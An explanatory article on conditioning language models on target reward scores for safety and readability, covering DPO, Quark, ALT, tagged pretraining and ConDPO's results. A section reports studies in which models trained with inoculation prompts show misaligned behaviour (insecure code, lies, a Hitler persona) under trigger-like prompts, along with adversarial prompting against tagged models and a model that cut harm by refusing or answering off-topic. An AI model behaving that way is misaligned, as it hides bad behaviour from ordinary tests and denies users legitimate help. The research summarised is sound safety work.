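# Does conditioning on a target reward keep language models' outputs safe and readable?

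## What does it mean to condition a language model on a target reward?

Reward-conditioned generation steers a language model with a score. Developers train the model on responses labeled with quality scores. When they use the model, they put a high score, the target reward, in the prompt, and the model should write the kind of response that earned such scores in training. The method needs no trial-and-error search for better answers, and one trained model can in principle serve many different targets. Researchers have tried it on qualities that ordinary preference training may neglect, chiefly toxicity and readability for the intended audience, with conflicting results. Some conditioned models became less toxic, but models trained with ConDPO, a conditioned form of a popular preference-training method, wrote responses as toxic and as hard to read as those from the unconditioned version,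 even with a perfect score in the prompt.

### Preference training and the DPO loss

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, computing this probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model generates a response by sampling from this probability distribution, so if it puts 30% of its probability on insulting replies, it will insult the user about three times in ten.

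Developers shape this distribution in three stages, which *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes. They first pretrain the model on a large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate given responses, usually good answers to instructions. SFT has no way to express that one response is worse than another, so the third stage uses preference pairs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, which becomes the chosen response, $y_w$, while the other becomes the rejected response, $y_l$.

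The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that fits the annotators' choices. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase its average score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ.

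Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response and multiply it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescale so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this formula gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

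$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\Delta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the response $y$ is under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi_\theta$ is kept close to the reference model.

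At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each training step raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The formula has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that the reference model imposes the constraint implicitly.

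The loss uses only the annotators' choices between responses and has no term for toxicity or reading level. If a developer cares about a quality that those choices may not reflect, they have to add an auxiliary reward, which is a separate score for that quality.

### Label the responses, then ask for a high score

Conditioning on a target reward gives the model a score as part of its input. Developers first score every training response and write the score next to it. When they use the model, they put a high score in the prompt. Conditional SFT, the simplest version, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a quality label in front of each response.

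The label can be a word or a number. A forum post, *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, describes the numerical variant for small models such as GPT-2. A learned linear function turns the score into a vector of the same length as a token's internal representation, and the network processes it like any other token. The post's author sees two possible advantages over using one token for good responses and another for bad ones. A number keeps information that a two-way split discards, and a user could ask for a score of 2 when the best training response scored 1. The post leaves open whether asking for a higher score would produce a better response.

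Bad responses stay in the training set because the model can learn from them what a low-scoring response looks like. An insulting reply that scored 0.1 is a good example of how to answer when the target score is 0.1, even though it is a poor example of how to answer in general. The central insight of *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) is that suboptimal behaviour can serve as optimal supervision for a model conditioned on the score that the behaviour achieved.

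What should a model trained this way produce? Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer. Write $R$ for the score and $r$ for the target:

$$p(y \mid x, R=r) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(R=r \mid x, y)$$

The probability of a response given the requested score is its probability in the training data multiplied by the chance that it gets that score, rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same identity for agents that choose actions and are trained with unlimited data.

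Suppose a user asks how to get a noisy neighbour to turn the music down, and there are three candidate replies. The numbers in this example are invented, and the score, such as a human rating, can vary for the same reply.

| Reply | Probability before conditioning | Chance of the top score | Product | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a friendly talk and offers wording | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.46 |
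| "Ask him to stop." | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.51 |
| Insults the neighbour | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Conditioning on a high target lowers the probability of the insult from 30% to about 4% and more than doubles that of the helpful reply. But the curt reply is still the most likely of the three, because it was common to begin with and gets the top score fairly often, so a high target doesn't guarantee the best answer.

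If the scorer is deterministic, conditioning removes every reply that doesn't have the requested score and keeps the rest in their old proportions. If the score has no connection with the response, the formula's middle factor is the same for every reply and cancels, so the target changes nothing. A real network has to learn the left-hand side of the formula from labelled examples instead of carrying out the multiplication. How well it can do so depends on coverage, which is how often the data contain responses with the requested score for similar prompts.

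### Imitating high scores and searching for them

Reward maximization gives a different result for the same three replies. If the reward is the chance of a top score, the friendly suggestion earns 0.90, far more than the other two, so the model gives it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would push all of the probability onto the single highest-scoring text.

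The KL penalty in RLHF reduces the collapse. In the example, the penalized optimum gives the three replies 46%, 42% and 12% with $\beta = 0.5$, but the first reply gets 98% with $\beta = 0.1$. Korbak and colleagues show that this optimum is a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The two approaches coincide when the reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the chance of a top score, in which case penalized maximization yields exactly the last column of the table.

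That describes ideal solutions, and practice may differ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same distance from the original model, the penalty raised proxy reward (the measurable score that stands in for the quality actually wanted) but not true reward.

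Conditional SFT and standard reinforcement learning differ in practice in where they get better responses. Standard reinforcement learning generates new responses, scores them and trains the model towards those that score highest. It can find answers better than any in the data, but it can also find answers that score well without being good. Conditional SFT re-weights the kinds of responses that people or models have already written. Its loss is lowest when the model matches the labelled data, whereas the DPO loss on any given pair keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. ConDPO is a hybrid that places a target score in the prompt and then trains with a loss that compares two responses.

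Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A conditioned model can therefore go wrong because the score measures the wrong thing or because the model didn't learn what the score meant during training, and these problems need largely different remedies.

### From control codes to the Decision Transformer

Language models had something close to a target reward by 2019. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a particular subreddit or Amazon reviews. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of texts $x$ given a code $c$, and a user could then choose the code. Review text could also carry a second code for its star rating. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) generated positive and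 negative text from CTRL for a comparison by adding a high or low rating to the reviews code. However, a star rating describes the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the writing.

The reward version came from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed that an agent take rewards as inputs instead of predicting them, as commands to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Any past experience can then serve as an example of obeying the command to get whatever reward the agent got. He also described commands to get *more than* a given amount, which means replacing $R=r$ with $R>r$ in the identity above.

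Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm takes all recorded stretches that began in the same situation and earned the same reward in the same number of steps, and counts the share in which the agent began with a given action. Exact matches are rare, so a neural network replaces the count and generalizes. The paper states that the method does not formally maximize reward. Keeping only the best episodes so far biases it towards higher rewards, but the agent may then stop producing low rewards when given them as targets. For evaluation, the researchers cautiously set the target to the average return of the best recent episodes. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by contrast, describes the method as simply setting the input to the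 maximum reward.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then applied the idea to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The network reads a sequence of desired returns, states and actions from recorded play and predicts the next action. The desired return acts as a prompt, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent collects it. On every task tested, the return achieved rose with the return requested. The requested and achieved returns matched almost perfectly on Pong and two simulated walking tasks. On the game Seaquest, the agent could respond to requests above the best episode in its data, though Chen, Lu and colleagues claim such extrapolation only for some tasks.

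They also tested whether the method does more than imitate the best data. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, copying the top 10% of the experience did as well (an average score of 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer). But with scarce data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on the game Breakout, against 28.5 for copying the top 10% and 138.9 for copying everything, although on Qbert copying everything was slightly ahead. These results fit the view that conditioning is selective imitation, in which the model still learns something about the task from the weaker examples.

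It is less clear how much of this carries over to text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the Decision Transformer's central limitation is its difficulty with stitching, which means joining the good parts of several mediocre episodes into one good one. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), which includes ConDPO, treats an entire response as a single action, so there are no intermediate rewards to subtract from the target. The only parts of the game-playing agents' method that remain are labeling responses with their rewards during training and requesting a target reward at generation.

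### Scores for safety and reading level

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful. Badrinath and colleagues use toxic-bert, which covers six categories: toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material. Their safety reward is one minus the highest of the six probabilities, so a high probability in any one category makes the reward low. The classifier is a proxy reward like any other, though they treat it as ground truth for the experiment.

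Reading grade level is the school grade at which a formula judges a text readable. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula, for example, needs only the average number of words per sentence and of syllables per word. Badrinath and colleagues aim at grades 4 to 9 in American schools and convert the grade $g$ into a reward

$$r_{\text{read}} = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{9-g}{5},\,0\right),\,1\right)$$

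which is 1 at grade 4 or below and 0 at grade 9 or above. They then add the two into a composite reward, a weighted sum in one number: $R = 0.05\,r_{\text{read}} + 0.95\,r_{\text{safe}}$. A response at grade 7 whose worst toxicity probability is 0.02 gets $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.951$. Rewriting it for fourth-graders lifts the total to 0.981, and rewriting it for lawyers lowers it to 0.931. Reading level can never move this composite by more than 0.05.

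The figures 0.05 and 0.95 are preference weights, which set how much each objective matters rather than the score to be reached on it. The literature does not always distinguish the two. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train agents on the same experience re-scored under altered versions of the reward. Despite the name, this is closer to varying the weights than to requesting a score. A target can also be a vector of returns with one entry for each objective, as in the conditioning identity in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

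When two objectives conflict, there may be no single best model. Suppose model A has a safety score of 0.98 and writes at grade 10, model B has 0.95 and grade 6, and model C has 0.94 and grade 8. B is both safer and easier to read than C. Choosing between A and B means trading safety against readability. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

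Badrinath and colleagues mostly use a relative measure to compare the safety of trained models. For the most unsafe prompts in their evaluation set, they calculate the share of the six categories in which the model's response scores as more unsafe than the response the annotators chose. This relative violation rate depends on how safe the chosen responses were, so it is not the percentage of toxic outputs.

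"Unreadable" has two meanings in this literature. In work on reading level, it means written above the intended grade, so a mortgage contract in flawless English can still be unreadable to a ten-year-old. Elsewhere, it means that the text lacks fluency and is broken, repetitive or incoherent for any reader. Korbak and colleagues list the usual symptoms of this second kind when reward maximization goes too far. Researchers detect them with measures such as the frequency of repetitions or perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. A grade formula cannot replace those measures, because it would give an excellent grade to the same short word repeated forty times in short sentences.

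## Does conditioning on a single safety score reduce toxic text?

A model writes much less toxic text when researchers score text for toxicity alone and then ask the model for the best score. In the two best-known experiments, the main measure of toxicity fell by more than 90%, though not to zero. Both experiments are early, from 2022 and 2023, and used models with fewer than a billion parameters that continue text instead of answering a user.

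### Quark: score, sort, train, repeat

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, tried to make GPT-2 large, a model that OpenAI had trained on web text, unlearn toxic language. Their prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes continuations for 85,000 training prompts, and Google's Perspective API, an online service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, scores each one.
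2. The program sorts the continuations by score and cuts the list into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, a new symbol whose internal representation the model learns.
3. The model trains on continuations from all five quantiles, with the matching reward token in front of each prompt.
4. The trained model writes new continuations with the best quantile's token in the prompt. These join the pool, and the program returns to step 2.

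At use, the best token serves as the target reward. Step 3 maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_k}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of examples in quantile $k$, $r_k$ is its token and $p_0$ is the original model. The first term is conditional SFT, with equal weight on every quantile. The second is a KL penalty at each token $t$, with $\beta = 0.05$.

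The reward tokens stand for ranks in the pool, so their meaning shifts as the pool gets less toxic. Toxicity fell during training under every token, including the worst. At any point in training, higher-ranked tokens also gave less toxic text than lower-ranked ones.

For the main test, Lu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 other prompts, all non-toxic. They compared Quark with three methods that steer the original model during generation (PPLM, GeDi and DExperts), with further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values mean more fluent text.

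| Method | Highest toxicity score in 25 continuations (average) | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

When conditioned on the best token, the model still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for about 350 of the 10,000 prompts. Its fluency hardly suffered, whereas every method except PPO and Quark raised perplexity to nearly three times its original level or more.

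The same API scored the model's text in both training and evaluation, so the human ratings are an important separate check. Raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO were each judged less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as less toxic than every baseline. On creative-writing prompts, a kind Quark had not trained on, raters judged it less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%. The API found at least one toxic continuation for 1.8% of those prompts with Quark and 61.0% with the original GPT-2.

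Quark can also make text more fluent. With a reward for varied wording, raters' average fluency score for a smaller GPT-2 rose from 1.89 to 2.75. A loss that directly penalizes repetition did slightly better by itself (2.90), and combining it with Quark raised the score to 3.92. But each experiment used a single reward, and Lu and colleagues left controlling several at once to future work. They also say that Quark does not guarantee safety. One precaution they suggest is to delete the parameters of the lowest-reward tokens before releasing a model, so that nobody can use those tokens to request toxic text.

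### Good and bad tags from the start of training

Quark repairs a model that has already learned from toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead added the labels during pretraining. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of documents. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and used the score to put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it.

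A sentence counted as good only if its estimated probability of being toxic was no higher than 0.00056. The researchers report that only about the safest 5% of sentences met this threshold, so the bad tag covered a lot of harmless text as well as toxic text. To generate text, they started the model with the good tag and set the probability of both tags to zero from then on. Otherwise the model could have written a bad tag before its next sentence, as it had seen in training, and continued from there.

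They then drew 4,096 samples without any prompt. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about 8% as high. The tagged model's toxicity was still falling when training ended. It kept most of its general ability, averaging 71.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 72.1 for ordinary pretraining. Its samples were somewhat less varied.

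Korbak and colleagues also tried four other ways to use the scores, including filtering, which drops the worst documents, and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring sentences. In the toxicity experiments, tagging gave the lowest toxicity score of all the methods and stayed closest to GPT-3, which they used as the reference for general capability.

Hostile prompts changed the ranking. Another language model wrote prompts intended to draw offensive responses, building on the most effective ones over ten rounds. The tagged model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score rose from round to round with no clear plateau. The most effective prompt found against each model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the tagged model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. The unlikelihood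 model's robustness came with a lower GLUE score (68.8) and poor accuracy on a reading test. So the tagged model can still produce toxic text when asked for good text, and someone who controls the rest of the prompt can partly override the tag.

The researchers also pretrained models in the ordinary way and introduced the tags only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. These models ended up clearly more toxic than the model trained with tags throughout, and the gap was widest for the one that started latest. The same pattern held under hostile prompts. Most developers add labels late, during fine-tuning, so they may not get the full 92% reduction.

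### Words in place of numbers

Quark's reward tokens have no meaning to the model before training. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) introduced ALT, which keeps most of Quark's procedure but replaces the five tokens with five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". With "nontoxic" in the prompt, GPT-2 large produced at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 0.4% of the test prompts. Perplexity was 12.3, about the same as Quark's.

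The Perspective API changed after the older methods were tested, so comparisons with them need some care. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues re-evaluated the original Quark model with the newer version, its share fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. ALT still does better than Quark after this correction. Its advantage over PPO is harder to judge, because the reported 62% reduction compares ALT's score from the new API with PPO's score from the old one.

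Abadal Lloret and colleagues list choosing a high reward to condition on among the challenges of reward-conditioned methods. With a numerical scale, a developer has to guess which number will produce the best behaviour, and the highest number may be rare in the training data. The five phrases avoid part of this problem because the top phrase always labels a fifth of the pool. Words probably also help because a pretrained model has already been trained on ordinary text containing "nontoxic".

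The researchers also tested dialogue, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 gave each response one of four labels, ranging from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". When conditioned on the best label, the model gave 50% fewer harmful responses and 49% more harmless and very helpful ones. This result was far weaker than the one on GPT-2, but the model still produced fewer harmful responses than a comparison model trained with DPO. A version that used the same judgments written as numbers also became less harmful, but it did so by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or giving an unrelated reply.

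When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments on summaries instead of choosing from fixed labels, the trained model was no better than the one it started from. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, which the researchers suspect was the reason. On the toxicity task, the method needed its KL penalty because without it the model could reach low toxicity by writing gibberish. Lu and colleagues had found a much smaller effect when they dropped the penalty from Quark, with perplexity rising only from 12.7 to 13.3.

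### Labels for harm in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained the models with a single tag that marks potentially unsafe content. They inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length, and never in safe ones. They use the tag to filter text during generation instead of having the user request a good score. A search procedure called Safe Beam Search keeps several candidate texts going at once and checks how likely the model is to write the tag next in each. It discards the half with the highest probability of the tag and continues with the most likely of the remaining texts.

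The measure here is attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, which is broader than rude language. Before any instruction tuning, the rate was 44% with ordinary pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining. Instruction tuning with safety examples then brought all the models close to zero. The differences came back after a further round of training on harmless maths problems:

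| Training | Attack success after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Adding harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals as well | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education texts as well | 20.0% |
| Adding the harm tag as well | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, harm tag only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

Rewritten and additional data account for nearly 19 points of the drop from 38.8% to about 8%, and the label accounts for roughly 12. The last row is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels have less effect when added late. Surprisingly, removing harmful text altogether made the model more compliant with harmful requests (second row). Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe material and so not having learned how to respond to it, which is an argument for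 labelling bad text instead of removing it.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, much of the same team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tag and the rewritten data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning gave the safest models. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, the base models were safest with the 20% or 60% start. Early starts also made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations. This fits the idea that steering by a label depends on how well the model has learned what the label marks, although the early-start models also saw more of the rewritten data.

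Labels other than safety scores can also reduce toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses a document's web address as the label. When the paper repeated Korbak and colleagues' sampling test with Wikipedia's address in the prompt, average toxicity fell, even for a model trained without such labels. The model trained with them ended up less toxic. Some of the effect therefore comes from what models learn in ordinary pretraining about the kind of text that follows an encyclopedia's address.

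Other researchers have changed the loss instead of the prompt. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes continued pretraining of a model with a billion parameters on a mix that included 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents. One variant does not train the model to predict the toxic tokens, and the other trains it to give them lower probability. A model trained this way needs no target, so there is no tag for a user to change. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) still cites Korbak and colleagues' work as an early success with tags.

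### Can behaviour learned under the bad label appear under the good one?

A conditioned model is trained to write insults when its prompt contains the bad label. That training might also lead it to write some insults under the good label. None of the toxicity studies measured this directly, but their results provide some indirect evidence.

Korbak and colleagues gave the good tag to training sentences with a toxicity probability of 0.00056 or less, yet the text generated under that tag averaged 0.0011, about twice the limit. The comparison is rough, because they scored training text sentence by sentence but scored generated samples whole, and a few very toxic samples could account for the average. Even so, some of the output probably exceeded the limit. But the tagged model was less toxic than the filtered one, which was trained without the most toxic documents. One would expect the opposite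 if toxicity from the badly tagged text leaked heavily into output under the good tag.

In a similar test of Quark, Lu and colleagues trained one version on the cleanest quantile alone. With this version, 1.4% of validation prompts had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for the standard version, so training on the lower quantiles may have made the outputs slightly more toxic. However, the restricted version's text was far more monotonous, with the measure of varied word pairs down from 0.79 to 0.43, and its perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. It may have memorized a narrow range of safe phrases.

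The closest direct evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a training method with a similar structure. Developers put an instruction that asks for or permits an unwanted trait before training examples that show it, then leave the instruction out when the model is used. The instruction is in effect a label for bad text, written as a sentence. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the method is meant to teach the model to show the trait only when a contextual trigger is present. The paper also warns that leakage might be greater in some contexts.

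In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for those contexts. They trained models on insecure code, on obvious lies and on answers in the persona of Hitler, each with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well in standard tests, but the bad behaviour returned under the inoculation prompt, under harmless system prompts of a similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

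That should worry anyone who relies on a pair of tags, since "good" and "bad" are similar in form and opposite in meaning. The parallel isn't exact, because in conditional training the model also sees thousands of acceptable examples under the good tag, which teaches it the contrast and seems to help. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a clean 5% of the training examples had neutral prompts instead of the inoculation prompt, and leakage was lower when those neutral prompts varied than when they were all the same.

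Ordinary tests can also miss the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mix. Similarly, a model conditioned on the good label might produce little toxic text on everyday prompts but much more on prompts that resemble its training text with the bad label.

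*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) separates two measurements that would also suit reward-conditioned models. Leakage is how often the unwanted trait appears under prompts that don't ask for it, and the trigger rate is how often it appears under the inoculation prompt and slight rewordings of it. For a model with quality tags, leakage would show whether the good label is safe in normal use, and the trigger rate would show how much harm someone could do by misusing the bad label.

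### One objective and a label tied to it

The successful toxicity experiments each tried to improve one thing and took their labels directly from a score for it. Korbak and colleagues tagged every sentence in their data using the same classifier they later used to score the output. The dialogue experiment, in which one label combined harmlessness with helpfulness, had the weakest result. A label that records which response annotators preferred would be even less direct, because people can prefer a response for many reasons besides its politeness.

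Quark and ALT also benefited from repeated sampling. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Quark in which the original GPT-2 supplied all the training text, so the model learned from labelled examples but never from its own improved attempts. It produced at least one toxic output among 25 continuations for 18.3% of validation prompts. The original model did so for 52.0% of test prompts, so labels alone accounted for much of the reduction, but the full method reached 3.5%. Sampling with random reward tokens instead of the best one gave 10.9%. Sampling with the best token each time added cleaner text to the training pool, so that token came to represent cleaner text than GPT-2 had usually written at the start.

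Repeated sampling isn't essential, since Korbak and colleagues succeeded without it. But their training data had billions of tokens, with a label on almost every sentence from the first step. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs has neither repeated sampling nor early labels, because it adds no new responses as the model improves and starts from a model that has finished pretraining.

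## What happened when a preference-trained model was asked for a perfect safety and readability score?

Even with a perfect score in its prompt, a model trained with ConDPO produced outputs that were no safer or easier to read than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Badrinath and colleagues reported this test in an appendix, as an extra comparison for their proposed method. They released the paper in 2024 as *Hybrid Preference Optimization* and published a later version, *Unified Preference Optimization*, in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

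### A score in every prompt

The experiment used LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The training data combined three public collections of preference pairs. Anthropic HH contains conversations with an AI assistant, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, and SHP contains Reddit answers, with readers' votes as the preferences. Badrinath and colleagues did not consider toxicity or reading level when choosing this mixture.

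The researchers scored each response with their composite reward, which is 95% safety and 5% readability. A response gets full marks for readability at grade 4 or below and none at grade 9 or above. A Python library computes the grade as a consensus of several readability formulas. The researchers chose the preference weights by intuition, because they considered toxicity more important to prevent, and didn't tune them for the main results. With equal weights, their own method got a better overall rating from GPT-4 but was less safe.

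ConDPO writes this score into the prompt, rounded to two decimals, and otherwise trains as DPO does. At test time, every prompt specified a score of 1.0, which is a strict target. With rounding, a training response needed a composite of at least 0.995 to get the top label, so a completely harmless response also had to be at about a fourth-grade level. A harmless response at a ninth-grade level got 0.95. A response at a fourth-grade level missed the top label if its worst toxicity probability was much above 0.005.

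The idea came from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, but ConDPO appears to leave out an important part of their method. Suppose a judge model gives two replies to the same prompt scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues turn this pair into two training examples. When the target $g$ is 0.9, the better reply counts as preferred. When the target is 0.6, the worse one does, because its score matches the request. This reversal is called relabelling, and it follows from rewarding each response by how close its score $r(x,y)$ comes to the target:

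$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Relabelling doubles the number of training pairs and makes the right answer depend on the target. Badrinath and colleagues don't mention reversing preferences in this way. In ConDPO as they describe it, the response that annotators chose is always preferred, whatever target is in the prompt, so the model can reduce its loss while ignoring the target.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the gap between their method and the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ as the number of training pairs $N$ grows. The proof covers DPO on relabelled data with an added SFT term. ConDPO's description includes neither the relabelling nor the SFT term, so its failure is weak evidence about the method it imitates.

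Computing time was one reason for the simplification. Badrinath and colleagues group Zhang's method with techniques that need fresh responses from the model during training, and ruled out comparisons with all of them. Generating 512 responses with LLaMA-13B took them between 40 minutes and two and a half hours on eight A100 graphics processors. They estimate that a full training run with fresh responses would take at least 26 days. ConDPO needs only the existing pairs and one extra number in each prompt.

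### No improvement over DPO, and worse than before DPO

The evaluation set had 512 prompts. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's response with the one annotators had chosen, in random order, and picked the one that was safer, more helpful, and not unnecessarily long or complex. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picked the model's response. The relative violation rate covers only the most unsafe 10% of prompts, about 51. MODPO, which other researchers developed, is a version of DPO that builds the auxiliary rewards into the loss.

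| Training of LLaMA-13B | GPT-4 win rate (higher is better) | Relative violation rate (lower is better) | Average readability reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.4% | 34.9% | 0.48 |
| DPO | 36.1% ± 4.3 | 50.2% ± 5.0 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| MODPO | 38.8% ± 4.2 | 46.8% ± 5.0 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| ConDPO, target 1.0 | 39.4% ± 4.4 | 51.5% ± 5.0 | 0.28 ± 0.04 |

ConDPO's violation rate is 1.3 points higher than DPO's and its readability reward is 0.01 lower, but both differences are far too small to be meaningful. Its win rate is 3.3 points higher, which could easily be chance given margins of more than 4 points on each side, though Badrinath and colleagues count it as an improvement.

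The readability result is the easiest to interpret because it needs no comparison with another model. A harmless response needed a readability reward of about 0.9, or roughly grade 4, to be labeled 1.0. ConDPO averaged 0.28, the same as if every response had been at grade 7.6.

The comparison with SFT is worse for ConDPO. After SFT alone, LLaMA-13B had a violation rate of 34.9% and a readability reward of 0.48. DPO made both considerably worse, and ConDPO with a target of 1.0 did not improve on DPO in either measure.

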